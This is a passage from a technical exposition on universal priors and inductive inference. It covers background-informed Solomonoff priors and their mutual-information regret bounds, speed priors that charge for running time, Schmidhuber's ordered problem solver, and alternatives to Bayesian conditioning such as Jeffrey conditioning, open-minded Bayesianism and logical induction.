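Ebtekar and colleagues base their justification on which predictors a forecaster could use. They give the reference machine an extra input tape, q, holding all the information the forecaster already has, such as the software on a computer and a snapshot of the web. The program still consists of random bits, but it can look things up on q. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

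On such a machine, program length measures how accessible something is. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*. The full text is a long string, and a compressed file is shorter. A short command is enough on a computer with internet access, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Similarly, a short command can download a pretrained language model that would take an enormous number of bits to write out.

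The length of a learner therefore depends on when and where someone wants to use it. The transformer, the neural network architecture behind current language models, is easy to specify today but would have seemed inaccessible in 1960. Ebtekar and colleagues do not settle how much of its design is a historical accident and how much anyone with unlimited computing power could have derived from the task of predicting language.

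More stored information does not always help. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book in it would generally be as long as the book itself, so having the library would not make the book easier to specify.

A finite q can be built into a new universal machine, so M^q is still a universal prior of the usual kind. The learner machine above, for example, has Laplace's rule built in as background information. If q contains interpreters for several machines, a program can use any of them. A forecaster who has both the learner machine and the coin machine can therefore specify Laplace's rule with a pointer to the learner machine, one more bit, and a fixed routine for following the pointer, instead of the 1,100 bits that the rule takes on the coin machine.

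### Regret and shared information

How much can M^q lose to a predictor whose code is not on the tape? The usual bound is the length of that code, given q. Ebtekar and colleagues replace it with the amount of information that the code contains about the data. Let p be the code, and let M^(p,q) be the universal prior with both p and q as background. The algorithmic mutual information between p and the data x is the number of bits by which access to p reduces the log loss:

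MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)]

Let μ_p be the predictor with code p. For every sequence x, even one chosen by an adversary, Theorem 3 in their paper states that, up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine,

regret of M^q relative to μ_p ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) ≤ MI^q(p : x)

The proof begins with a forecaster who has p as background. A short, fixed instruction is enough to run it, so M^p(x) is at least 2^(−c) · μ_p(x) for some constant c. The regret is the logarithm of μ_p(x)/M^q(x), and therefore

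log₂ [μ_p(x) / M^q(x)] ≤ log₂ [M^p(x) / M^q(x)] + c

Multiplying and dividing by M^(p,q)(x) splits the logarithm on the right into a difference:

log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] − log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^p(x)]

The term before the minus sign is the information p adds to q, and the subtracted term is the information q adds to p. A program can always ignore extra background information, so adding it increases the log loss by at most a constant. The subtracted term is therefore never far below zero, and leaving it out gives the simpler bound.

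Suppose a predictor's code has 5,000 bits that are not available from q. Of these, 100 are a copy of unpredictable bits that later appear in the data, and the other 4,900 are unrelated to the data. The length-based bound allows M^q to lose about 5,000 bits to this predictor, but the bound based on mutual information allows only about 100.

A forecaster cannot create such information by clever design. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if an r-bit program generates p from q and random bits, the expected mutual information between p and x is at most r bits plus a constant. If human designers are computable processes working from the information in q, they cannot reliably write a predictor that does much better than M^q. They might do so by luck or by including data that q lacks.

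Whether earlier data count as background or as part of the sequence also affects the regret. Suppose a forecaster faces 100 data sets, and the best learner for all of them takes 50 bits. If the forecaster starts afresh each time with the earlier data on q, the bound on regret is 50 bits per data set, or 5,000 in total. If they treat everything as one long sequence, the bound is 50 bits in total. However, starting afresh leaves more probability for unexpected data. After a long enough run of 0s, the forecaster who uses one long sequence gives a 1 a probability close to zero, while the one who starts afresh always gives it at least some fixed positive probability.

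### A learner with an endless random seed

Many learning procedures use random numbers, for example to set the initial weights of a neural network. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a predictor whose code consists of a finite program followed by an endless string of random bits. No finite program can produce that string, so the predictor's complexity is infinite and the bound based on length is useless. But the random bits are unrelated to the data, so the mutual information is small.

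We can see why by averaging the predictor's probabilities over all possible seeds. If the finite program has 500 bits, M^q's regret relative to this average is at most 500 bits plus a constant. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the learner with a random seed assigns the data at least 2^k times the average probability is at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million for k = 20. So M^q almost certainly loses at most about 520 bits, plus the constant, to the learner with a randomly chosen seed.

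If the seed had a million bits instead of infinitely many, the learner with that seed would have a weight of about 2^(−1,000,500). Apart from the constant, the data would almost certainly never raise this weight by more than a factor of about 2^520. This hypothesis therefore gets almost no weight, but the mixture's predictions are hardly worse, because the mixture also includes learners with other seeds. Estimating the possible loss from length alone would overstate it by a factor of nearly 2,000.

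### Whether simplicity does any work

Some writers have used universal priors to defend Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. They argue that these priors favour short programs and converge to the truth whenever the data come from a computable source, so preferring simpler hypotheses leads to the truth. If that were right, a learner's extra length would be a reason to think it less likely to be correct.

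Sterkenburg rejects this argument, using a proof by Wood and colleagues that universal machines and mixtures are equivalent. Favouring short programs on some universal machine is the same as mixing all the lower-semicomputable hypotheses, with weights that a program can approximate from below. Any mixture converges to the truth if the true hypothesis is one of its members. The argument is then just that predictors that assume a lower-semicomputable source are reliable if there is one, which has nothing to do with simplicity.

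For example, suppose a fixed rule has a weight of 2^(−20) and a learner has 2^(−100). If we swap the weights, the mixture's total log loss will exceed the learner's by at most 20 bits and the fixed rule's by at most 100, and the mixture will still converge to whichever is true. The learner's low original weight is therefore no evidence that it is false.

The 2026 theorem doesn't fix the argument for Occam's razor, and Ebtekar and colleagues themselves ask what simplicity is supposed to be relative to. Their proof also begins with a dominance inequality. They add a reason to care about which hypotheses have large weights, which is that forecasters want to do nearly as well as any predictor they could have used instead. This fits Sterkenburg's 2016 suggestion that computability is more plausible as a limit on our methods than on the world.

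This answers much of the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary. On this account, two people with different information should have different priors. But the constants still depend on the reference machine that reads q. If everyone used the coin machine, every predictor except the fair coin would start up to 1,000 bits further behind, whatever was on the tape. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on a machine that is accessible from physics and keeps the constants small, which narrows the choice without eliminating it.

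### Approximations that may never agree

Defenders of universal priors often answer the objection about the choice of machine by pointing out that the priors converge as data accumulate. To the objection that these priors can't be computed, they reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers conflict.

By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure assigns probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. These sequences can differ between two approximations, so one may assign probability zero to something that the other gives a positive probability. The usual convergence theorem then doesn't apply. Neth uses a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to show that at least one of the two priors must give a positive probability to polarisation, in which the largest difference between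 the probabilities they assign to the same event approaches one, the maximum, as shared evidence accumulates.

He illustrates the problem with two priors, one that treats the data as fair coin flips and another that assigns probability 1 to an endless run of 0s. After any number of 0s, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it a probability of 1. This shows that computability alone doesn't ensure agreement, although neither prior is a serious approximation to M.

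Polarisation can also have very little effect on predictions. Hutter's prior gives half its weight to a coin that always lands heads. As heads accumulate, the probability that the coin will land heads forever approaches one under this prior but stays at zero under Laplace's rule. Yet after 98 heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.9999 under Hutter's prior and 0.99 under Laplace's rule, and the difference keeps shrinking with further heads.

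One could require all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same events. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which conflicts with the aim of learning every computable pattern.

Another response is that the approximations are only tools for calculating what M would predict. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if an agent could have an incomputable prior. He doubts that any physical agent can, because physical agents seem able to represent and act on only computable probabilities.

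The 2026 theorem does not resolve this dilemma. M^q is incomputable, and the theorem does not guarantee that two people who approximate it with limited computing power will eventually agree. Ebtekar and colleagues present M^q as an ideal for unlimited computation and do not analyse the best trade-off between data and computing time.

### Guesses and actions

The theorem also covers only log loss, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a forecaster guesses each bit by choosing the one to which M^q assigns the higher probability. An adversary can make every guess wrong by always supplying the other bit. Over a million bits, the forecaster makes a million mistakes, while the better of "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" makes at most 500,000. Both rules have very short programs and contain almost no information about the data, so their mutual information with the data cannot bound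 the forecaster's regret.

No computable source would produce this sequence, because constructing it requires M^q's exact predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a bound for other losses might hold if it also included the information the data contain about which programs halt, but they leave this to future work.

The theorem also does not protect an agent from a dogmatic prior, because it compares predictors only on the data the agent actually received. An agent that never opens the left door can predict those data almost perfectly.

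## Priors that also charge for running time

M does not count running time, so a program can replace stored information with an enormous search and keep nearly all its weight. The instruction "try every 200-bit number until one works" is only a few bits longer than the same instruction for 10-bit numbers, although the search can take 2^190 times as long. Other priors count running time as well as program length, so the weight they give a learner also depends on how it finds its answer.

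### Length plus the logarithm of time

Levin's measure Kt adds the two quantities. If |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print the string x, then

Kt(x) = min_p [ |p| + log₂ t(p, x) ]

Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as one more bit of code. A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps and a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand steps both have a penalty of about 40 bits.

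The logarithm comes from Levin search, which looks for a program whose output passes some quick test, such as being a factor of a given number. It sets a time limit T and runs each program p for at most T · 2^(−|p|) steps. If no output passes, it doubles T and starts again. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps, including the test, finishes once T reaches 2^ℓ · t. By the Kraft inequality, each round takes at most T steps, so all the rounds together take less than 4 · 2^ℓ · t. The base-2 logarithm of the search time is therefore at most ℓ + log₂ t + 2. *Algorithmic Information Theory* notes that Kt is the logarithm of this search time, excluding the test, and is therefore computable, unlike K.

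Levin (2026) states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of a 1984 paper, that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor. The factor is about 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the best program in bits, so it exceeds 10^30 for a 100-bit program. Both *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) say that this factor limits the method's practical use.

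### Storing a key or searching for it

Suppose a million bits of data come from a generator that scrambles a 200-bit key. Anyone with the key can predict every bit, but to anyone else the data look like fair coin flips. We assume that nobody can find the key faster than by trying every possible key.

One program stores the key. A second contains a short test that only the right key passes, and tries keys until one passes. Such a test exists only if the key has a short description. A third program is a learner with neither the key nor the test, so it has to try every key against the data seen so far.

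Suppose the generator's code takes 100 bits, the test takes 50, and the learner's instructions for comparing keys with data take 10. Printing the data takes about a million steps, which adds 20 bits, and checking one key takes about a thousand steps.

| Program | Code | Log loss | Log₂ of running time | Total under M | Total with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the key | 300 | 0 | 20 | 300 | 320 |
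| Searches with a built-in test | 150 | 0 | 210 | 150 | 360 |
| Learns the key from the data | 110 | 200 | 210 | 310 | 520 |

These totals should include log loss because a learner acts as a decoder, and the program that prints x also contains the encoded data.

Under M, the program with the test gets 2^150 times the weight of the one that stores the key. When the prior also counts running time, its weight is 2^40 times smaller than the other's. Storing a k-bit parameter takes k bits, and trying all 2^k values adds k bits to the logarithm of the running time, so the search saves nothing. The test and the time each trial takes add further bits.

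The learner does even worse, because it loses 200 bits before the data reveal the key and another 200 to the time penalty for the search. Under M, learning the key takes about as many bits as storing it, as with the coin's bias. With a penalty for running time, learning it by brute force takes about twice as many.

### Learners that don't search

The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule needs only running counts of heads and tails. Suppose this makes each prediction 20 times slower than predicting with a stored bias. The rule's time penalty is then larger by log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, however many flips there are. If the stored bias takes 20 more bits of code, it overtakes the rule after about 700 billion flips under M. With the time penalty, it overtakes after 1.75 billion, so the rule still leads for a long time.

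Two programs for the same learner can also have very different running times. For context tree weighting with a maximum depth of eight, adding up the trees one by one would take about 150 bits of log time, while the recursion takes about three because it makes only nine updates per symbol.

Over long sequences, the penalty depends mainly on how fast the running time grows. A learner that takes n² steps to process n symbols is penalised about 40 bits after a million symbols and 60 after a billion. If its running time instead doubles with each new symbol, the penalty grows by one bit per symbol, which on binary data cancels anything the learner could save relative to predicting a fair coin.

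### Schmidhuber's speed prior and a variant

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* turns these ideas into a prior over sequences. It starts from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. One procedure that produces such a prior first tosses a coin until it lands heads, and allows 2^i steps if this takes i tosses. It then runs a universal machine on random input, halving the remaining time whenever the machine reads a new bit. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x.

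For an ℓ-bit program that needs t steps, the right bits come up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The initial allowance also has to be about 2^ℓ · t steps, because each bit halves it, and the chance of that is about 1/(2^ℓ · t). Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor, the speed prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

Each bit of program length therefore counts twice. They propose a variant that counts it once:

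S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Both sums run over the programs that print x.

The "Total with time" column in the table corresponds to S_Kt. Under S_Fast, the total penalty is 620 bits for storing the key, 510 for searching with the built-in test, and 830 for learning from the data. Brute-force search with a test now beats storage, because each bit of code adds two bits to the penalty while each doubling of running time still adds one. A prior that penalises running time can therefore favour a very slow program if it penalises length more.

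Under either speed prior, the fastest programs eventually get the most weight. Suppose two programs make the same predictions, but one is 100 bits long and takes n² steps to output n symbols, while the other is 120 bits long and takes n steps. The odds under M stay at a million to one in favour of the slow program, whereas S_Kt gives the fast one more weight after about a million symbols.

### How well the speed priors predict

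Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for S_Kt that holds whenever a program can calculate the source's probabilities, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). Their bound covers any loss between 0 and 1 per symbol. Let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows the source, and let D be the expected regret of S_Kt under log loss, measured with natural logarithms. The expected extra loss from predicting with S_Kt is then at most

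2D + 2√(L · D)

D has a fixed limit for each computable source under M, but under S_Kt it can grow like log n, because the decoder's running time is a power of n and the logarithm of that time is a multiple of log n.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and D is 20 after a million flips. Someone who knows the bias and always guesses heads makes 300,000 mistakes on average, so L is 300,000. Predicting with S_Kt adds at most about 4,900 to that average. If the source is deterministic instead, L is zero, and with the same D the bound is 40 mistakes in total.

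For S_Fast, the paper proves a logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. S_Fast does worse on random data because it penalises program length twice. Encoding n fair coin flips takes about n bits of program, so S_Fast gives nearly every such sequence a log loss of about 2n bits. Filan and colleagues suspect that their result for random sources doesn't extend to S_Fast, but they leave the question open.

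### How long the priors take to compute

The prior that predicts more kinds of data also takes longer to compute. These are the times Filan and colleagues prove are enough to approximate each prior to any fixed relative accuracy:

| | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Any data | doubly exponential | exponential |
| Data that a program can compute in polynomial time | exponential | polynomial |

(In doubly exponential time, the exponent itself grows exponentially.)

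Their algorithm works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. After k phases, the programs not yet counted contribute at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast, so ten phases, or 18,434 steps, leave out less than one part in a thousand of the total possible probability. For S_Kt, the bound is only 2/(k+1), because each additional bit doubles the number of programs and halves their weights, leaving only a discount for the time needed to read them. Getting this bound below one in a thousand takes about 2,000 phases and 2^2011 steps.

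Neither prior has an approximation that always runs in polynomial time. The proof uses Putnam's diagonal construction. If such an approximation existed, its diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, so the approximation should make only a logarithmic number of mistakes on that sequence. But by construction, it would be wrong at every step.

### A program that changes how the search continues

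Levin search starts from scratch on each new problem. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a search that reuses earlier solutions. It stores every successful program permanently, and later programs can run these stored programs or edit copies of them. On each new task, the search spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on fresh programs, which must also solve all the earlier tasks.

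The search builds programs one instruction at a time and runs them as it builds them. When a program needs another instruction, the search tries the possible ones and gives each a share of time proportional to its probability. A whole program's probability is the product of its instructions' probabilities, and the negative logarithm of that product replaces program length. An instruction can also change the probabilities of later instructions, so a program can contain a rule for revising the search that is building it.

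Schmidhuber tested this with a language of 73 instructions. The first tasks were to write n 1s followed by n 2s, for n up to 30. Within about 0.3 days on a personal computer, the search found a short recursive program that solved them all. It then moved on to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The system couldn't get past three disks in a week without the earlier tasks, but after them it found a general solution in two to three more days and ran it on stacks of up to 30 disks.

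The solution has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions that appeared in the earlier program, and the other seven solve the puzzle. From the probabilities Schmidhuber gives, we can work out what the revision rule costs and saves:

- Its three instructions have a probability of 0.003, or 8.4 bits.
- Without it, the seven remaining instructions would take 44.4 bits. With it, they take 25.0.

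Four of the seven become much more probable, at 3.6 bits each instead of 9.0. The other three become slightly less probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. The net saving is 11 bits, which makes the program about 2,000 times more probable. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from several years to a few days.

The revision rule adds almost no running time. Changing the probabilities and assembling the solver's code takes fewer than 50 steps, compared with 33 billion steps to solve the 30-disk puzzle. A useless revision rule of the same length would do little harm, since programs beginning with it would get at most about 0.3% of the search time.

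Schmidhuber also bounds the running time of the whole search. If a program has probability P and solves the task in t steps, the search takes at most 8t/P steps, apart from hardware overheads. The factor of 8, equivalent to three bits, comes from splitting the time between extensions and fresh programs, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and restoring memory after failed attempts, each of which contributes a factor of two.

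The experiment depended a good deal on the designer's choices. Schmidhuber raised the initial probabilities of several instructions he expected to be useful. He also calculated that a language with only the seven instructions in the puzzle-solving part would give that part a probability of about one in 800,000, or 19.7 bits, compared with 33.3 bits for the full program with its revision rule. The method also relies on a sequence of related tasks, and he warned that working through a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task directly. As the store of old programs grows, finding the useful parts will generally take more bits.

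### A belief about the world or an allowance for computers

A penalty on running time can express a belief that the world is quick to compute. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that a deterministic machine with limited resources generates everything we observe. He infers that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, come from a fast pseudo-random generator, and that large-scale quantum computation will not work well. He also puts the probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far at no more than 2^(−n). The assumption fits S_Fast's proven loss bound, which covers deterministic sequences, but it is a strong claim about physics. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the prediction about hidden generators may be impossible to refute within any fixed period.

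If the world is quick to compute, we have a reason to doubt any hypothesis on which it performs an exhaustive search. It is less clear why a forecaster's own calculations should count against the forecaster. A coin doesn't calculate Krichevsky-Trofimov estimates, but the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule can predict the coin well without describing how it works. A slow learner could be equally useful, even in a world that is quick to compute.

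A person can also charge for time simply because computers are limited. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), for example, adopts a finite version of the speed prior because it is easier to compute than Solomonoff's. On this view, a slow learner's low weight says nothing about whether it predicts well. It reflects what the forecaster would have to spend to use it. (The same charge would lower the weight of short, slow programs that simulate reasoning agents.)

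The logarithm only partly suits this purpose. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, going from 2^30 to 2^31 steps takes about one more second, while going from 2^60 to 2^61 takes another 36 years. Kt adds one bit in both cases. That makes sense for someone who still has to find the program, because an extra bit of code also doubles the search. Someone who already has a learner only has to run it, which takes time proportional to the number of steps.

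A forecaster with a deadline could instead exclude every program that is too slow. Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a 1989 method of this kind by Vladimir Vovk, which sets limits in advance on running time and on how much of a program the machine may read. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, which S_Kt can't do. But Vovk's method is guaranteed to work only for sources within the chosen limits, whereas S_Kt covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. All but the tightest limits would allow the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule and exclude the learner that tries 2^200 keys.

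## Revision rules other than Bayesian conditioning

M changes its weights only by Bayesian conditioning. Conditioning on E sets the new probability of any claim A to the old probability of A and E together, divided by the old probability of E. Other learners discard old data, react to evidence they are unsure of, adopt hypotheses they had not thought of before, or change their minds after further thought. M can contain any of these learners if a program can compute the learner's probabilities for the next symbol from the symbols so far. M's regret relative to such a learner is at most the length of that program.

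### Discarding old data

Suppose a person starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, but can remember only the last two flips. After heads, heads, tails, they remember one head and one tail, and give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip. Someone who remembered all three flips would use Laplace's rule and give heads 3/5.

From the third flip on, the forgetful person gives heads a probability of 3/4 if the last two flips were heads, 1/4 if both were tails and 1/2 otherwise. Like any predictor, this one is also a hypothesis, and a programmer could write it as a Markov chain with fixed probabilities. Conditioning this hypothesis on the flips so far gives exactly the forgetful person's predictions, although the person does not revise their beliefs about the bias by conditioning.

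Forgetting can increase or reduce log loss:

| 1,000 flips | Laplace's rule | Last two flips only |
|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 70% of the time (average) | 885 bits | 994 bits |
| Alternating runs of 100 heads and 100 tails | 1,005 bits | 435 bits |

### Forecasts that contradict later predictions

The forgetful person also has beliefs that the hypothesis leaves out. After two heads, their beliefs about the bias imply a probability of 1/4 × 2/5, or 1/10, that the next two flips will both be tails. But if the first of those flips is tails, they will have forgotten one of the heads by the time they predict the second, and will give tails a probability of 1/2, so their step-by-step predictions multiply to 1/8.

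Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, multiply such one-step predictions and call the result the completed agent measure. It is a proper probability measure even if the agent's longer forecasts contradict its later predictions. M contains the completed measure, with its 1/8, but does not include the 1/10.

A bookmaker who knows about the forgetting can exploit the mismatch. Suppose the person buys and sells bets at prices equal to their own probabilities. After two heads, the bookmaker buys two tickets from the person. The first costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the fourth flip is tails, with a refund if the third flip is heads. The second costs 7.5 cents and pays 10 cents if the third flip is heads. If the third flip is heads, the bookmaker gets the refund on the first ticket and gains 2.5 cents on the second. If it is tails, the person now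 values the first ticket at 50 cents and buys it back at that price. The bookmaker then gains 10 cents on the first ticket and loses 7.5 cents on the second, which is again a gain of 2.5 cents.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and many philosophers use Dutch books to argue that rational people must update by conditioning. The universal prior depends only on program length, so it does not penalise a hypothesis for containing a learning procedure that is open to a Dutch book.

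### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held a view he called radical probabilism, which denies that every rational change of belief is a response to something the person has become certain of. The bookmaker above could set up the trades only by knowing in advance how the person would revise their beliefs, so on Jeffrey's view people can rationally change their minds in ways they had not planned.

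One remaining constraint is that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have tomorrow. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim but expects to be, on average, 60% sure tomorrow should already be 60% sure.

Jeffrey also proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a bias of 0.7 or 0.3, and someone glimpses a flip in poor light and becomes 80% sure that it landed heads. If A is "the flip landed heads" and c is its new probability, the new probability of any other claim B is

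P_new(B) = c · P(B | A) + (1 − c) · P(B | not A)

The probability that the bias is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.62 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the person had seen the head clearly, it would have risen to 0.7. This rule, Jeffrey conditioning, assumes that the glimpse does not change what heads or tails would imply about the bias.

The result can depend on the order of the evidence. If one glimpse sets the probability of heads to 80% and another sets it to 60%, the person ends up with whichever figure came last. Virtual evidence avoids this by assigning each glimpse a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the glimpse favours heads over tails. Starting from even odds, ratios of 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 multiply to 6 to 1 in either order, which makes heads about 86% likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended this method. It requires the glimpses to be independent of each other given how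 the coin landed.

Any change of belief can be written as virtual evidence if the possibilities are divided finely enough, unless the change gives a positive probability to something that had none. The notation therefore places almost no restriction on how people revise their beliefs. Building a learner still requires specifying where the likelihood ratios come from.

### Treating a message as data

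M's data are symbols that arrive with certainty, so it has no obvious way to represent a glimpse. Supporters of radical probabilism see this as a practical weakness. A teacher may want to give feedback on an abstract matter, such as how to reason about small samples, which is hard to express as an observation about the world.

One reply is that the learner can treat the message itself as data. Suppose a friend watches each flip and sends the message "heads, 80%" before the result appears in the sequence. One hypothesis assigns heads the stated 80% probability, while another learns how often heads actually follows the message. If only 60% of the messages are followed by heads, the second hypothesis eventually saves about 0.15 bits per message relative to the first. If its extra code takes 20 bits, it overtakes the first after about 160 messages, including those it needs to learn the rate.

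This reply works well when later symbols reveal whether the advice was good. But it changes where the likelihood ratio comes from. With virtual evidence, a teacher can specify that a remark counts 4 to 1 in favour of a claim. In M, each hypothesis includes its own interpretation of the remark, and conditioning on the data adjusts the hypotheses' weights. If no later symbol depends on the claim, the data cannot favour a hypothesis that includes the teacher's intended interpretation.

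### Weights that never settle, and "I don't know"

Conditioning can perform badly when every available hypothesis is false. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or with probability 2/3, but the coin is actually fair. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time they are, both weights return to 1/2. The next flip then moves the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, so they never settle. Over 1,000 flips, the person's expected log loss is about 73 bits higher than if they had predicted a fair coin.

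The person could avoid the loss by refusing to update. With both weights fixed at 1/2, they would always give heads a probability of 1/2. This rule differs from conditioning on the two coins, but M already contains a hypothesis that makes the same predictions, the fair coin. M's weight on each hypothesis also converges with probability one on data from any computable source, though the proof does not cover arbitrary sequences.

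Another suggestion is to add a "Socratic" hypothesis that stands for "I don't know". In some versions, its probabilities need not add up to one. Suppose it gives 0.6 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Its log loss is then 0.74 bits per flip on every sequence. The correct hypothesis for a coin with a bias of 0.7 loses 0.88 bits per flip on average, so the Socratic hypothesis eventually beats it because its probabilities are inflated.

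M excludes it because a semimeasure's probabilities can add up to at most one. With this restriction, the best way to express complete ignorance about each flip is to give both outcomes 1/2. Suppose a person's only other hypothesis is a coin with a bias of 0.7, and they give "I don't know" a weight of about one in a thousand. If half the flips land heads, "I don't know" becomes the more probable hypothesis after about 80 flips. The person then knows that their other hypothesis is poor, but they still have to think of a better one.

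### Adding hypotheses later

A standard Bayesian cannot adopt a hypothesis that was missing from the original list, because its probability is zero and conditioning never changes that. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who uses test strips to look for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five dishes she orders test positive, which has a probability of one in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and one in 3,125 if it is careless. She then wonders whether the strips are contaminated, in which case every test would be positive.

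Their open-minded Bayesian reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything nobody has yet proposed. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it a prior taken from the catch-all's share and calculates how the old data would have changed it. If the inspector gives all three explanations equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The odds between the two original hypotheses stay at 3.2 million to one in favour of a careless kitchen. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the same property of added models, using the statistician Dennis Lindley's phrase "extending the conversation".

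Wenmackers and Romeijn do not assign a numerical prior to the catch-all hypothesis, because no theory determines what it should be. One version of their method keeps symbols for the unknown quantities in every calculation. Another makes all probabilities conditional on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses. They prefer a hybrid, which uses these conditional probabilities and returns to the catch-all only when a new hypothesis arrives.

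### When late arrivals prevent convergence

Giving new hypotheses credit for old data can be dangerous if new ones keep arriving. Suppose an agent is predicting the flips of a fair coin and already gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. After 30 flips, someone proposes a hypothesis that reproduces all 30 and gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the next flip. The fair-coin hypothesis gave those 30 flips a probability of about one in a billion. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis ends up with about a thousand times the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent predicts heads with a probability close to 3/4.

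Later flips will discredit this new hypothesis, but another can then be added that fits the longer record. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this can go on forever, even if the priors of all the added hypotheses come from a limited reserve. The agent may then never converge to the truth, even though the true hypothesis is on its list. This problem doesn't arise if only finitely many hypotheses are added, because the agent is an ordinary Bayesian after the last addition.

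Their remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the agent did. The hypothesis then gets no credit for old data and enters with exactly the share of the weight that the agent sets aside for it. If the i-th new hypothesis gets a share p_i, every existing weight is multiplied by 1 − p_i.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let H be the true hypothesis, with a starting weight of w, and let P be the completed agent measure. After the data x, the weight of H is

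w · Π(1 − p_i) · H(x)/P(x)

where Π means the product over all newcomers so far. No weight can exceed one, so

P(x) ≥ w · Π(1 − p_i) · H(x)

This is the dominance inequality with an extra factor for the newcomers, the product of one minus each newcomer's starting share. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., this factor never falls below 1/2, so even infinitely many newcomers add at most one bit to the agent's regret relative to H. The thousandth newcomer starts with a share of about one in a million, so the agent's regret relative to it, counted from its arrival, is at most about 20 bits.

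Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, this agent's predictions for the next symbol converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They conjecture that its forecasts of all future events converge too. With this remedy, the food inspector also has to wait for more evidence. If the contaminated-strips hypothesis starts with a share of 1/4, it is still less probable than the careless-kitchen hypothesis after the first five tests. Five more positive tests would make it about a thousand times as probable.

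If a program generates the newcomers from the data, the whole open-minded agent is a single hypothesis in M. But a person's suggestions can contain information that isn't in the sequence. For example, if the thousandth newcomer has a 1,000-bit program, the general bound allows M to lose up to 1,000 bits to it, while the open-minded agent loses at most about 20 bits from the time of the suggestion. Two agents who receive different suggestions may also continue to disagree. Neth similarly concludes that Bayesians in general can count on converging only if they share substantive assumptions about the world.

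### Learning by thinking longer

People also change their minds by completing a calculation, without any new observation. Someone may reasonably give a probability of 10% to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. But if the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of arithmetic to be certain of the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to such claims and improves them over time. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%.

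An ordinary Bayesian mixture is a simple market of this kind. Suppose two bettors have $50 each, and one believes a coin will land heads with probability 0.7 while the other believes 0.3. The price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads is the average of their probabilities weighted by their money, or 50 cents. Each bettor divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to their own probabilities, so the first spends $35 on 70 heads tickets and $15 on 30 tails tickets. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has $70 and the second has $30. Their shares of the money match the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that Bayes' rule gives the two hypotheses.

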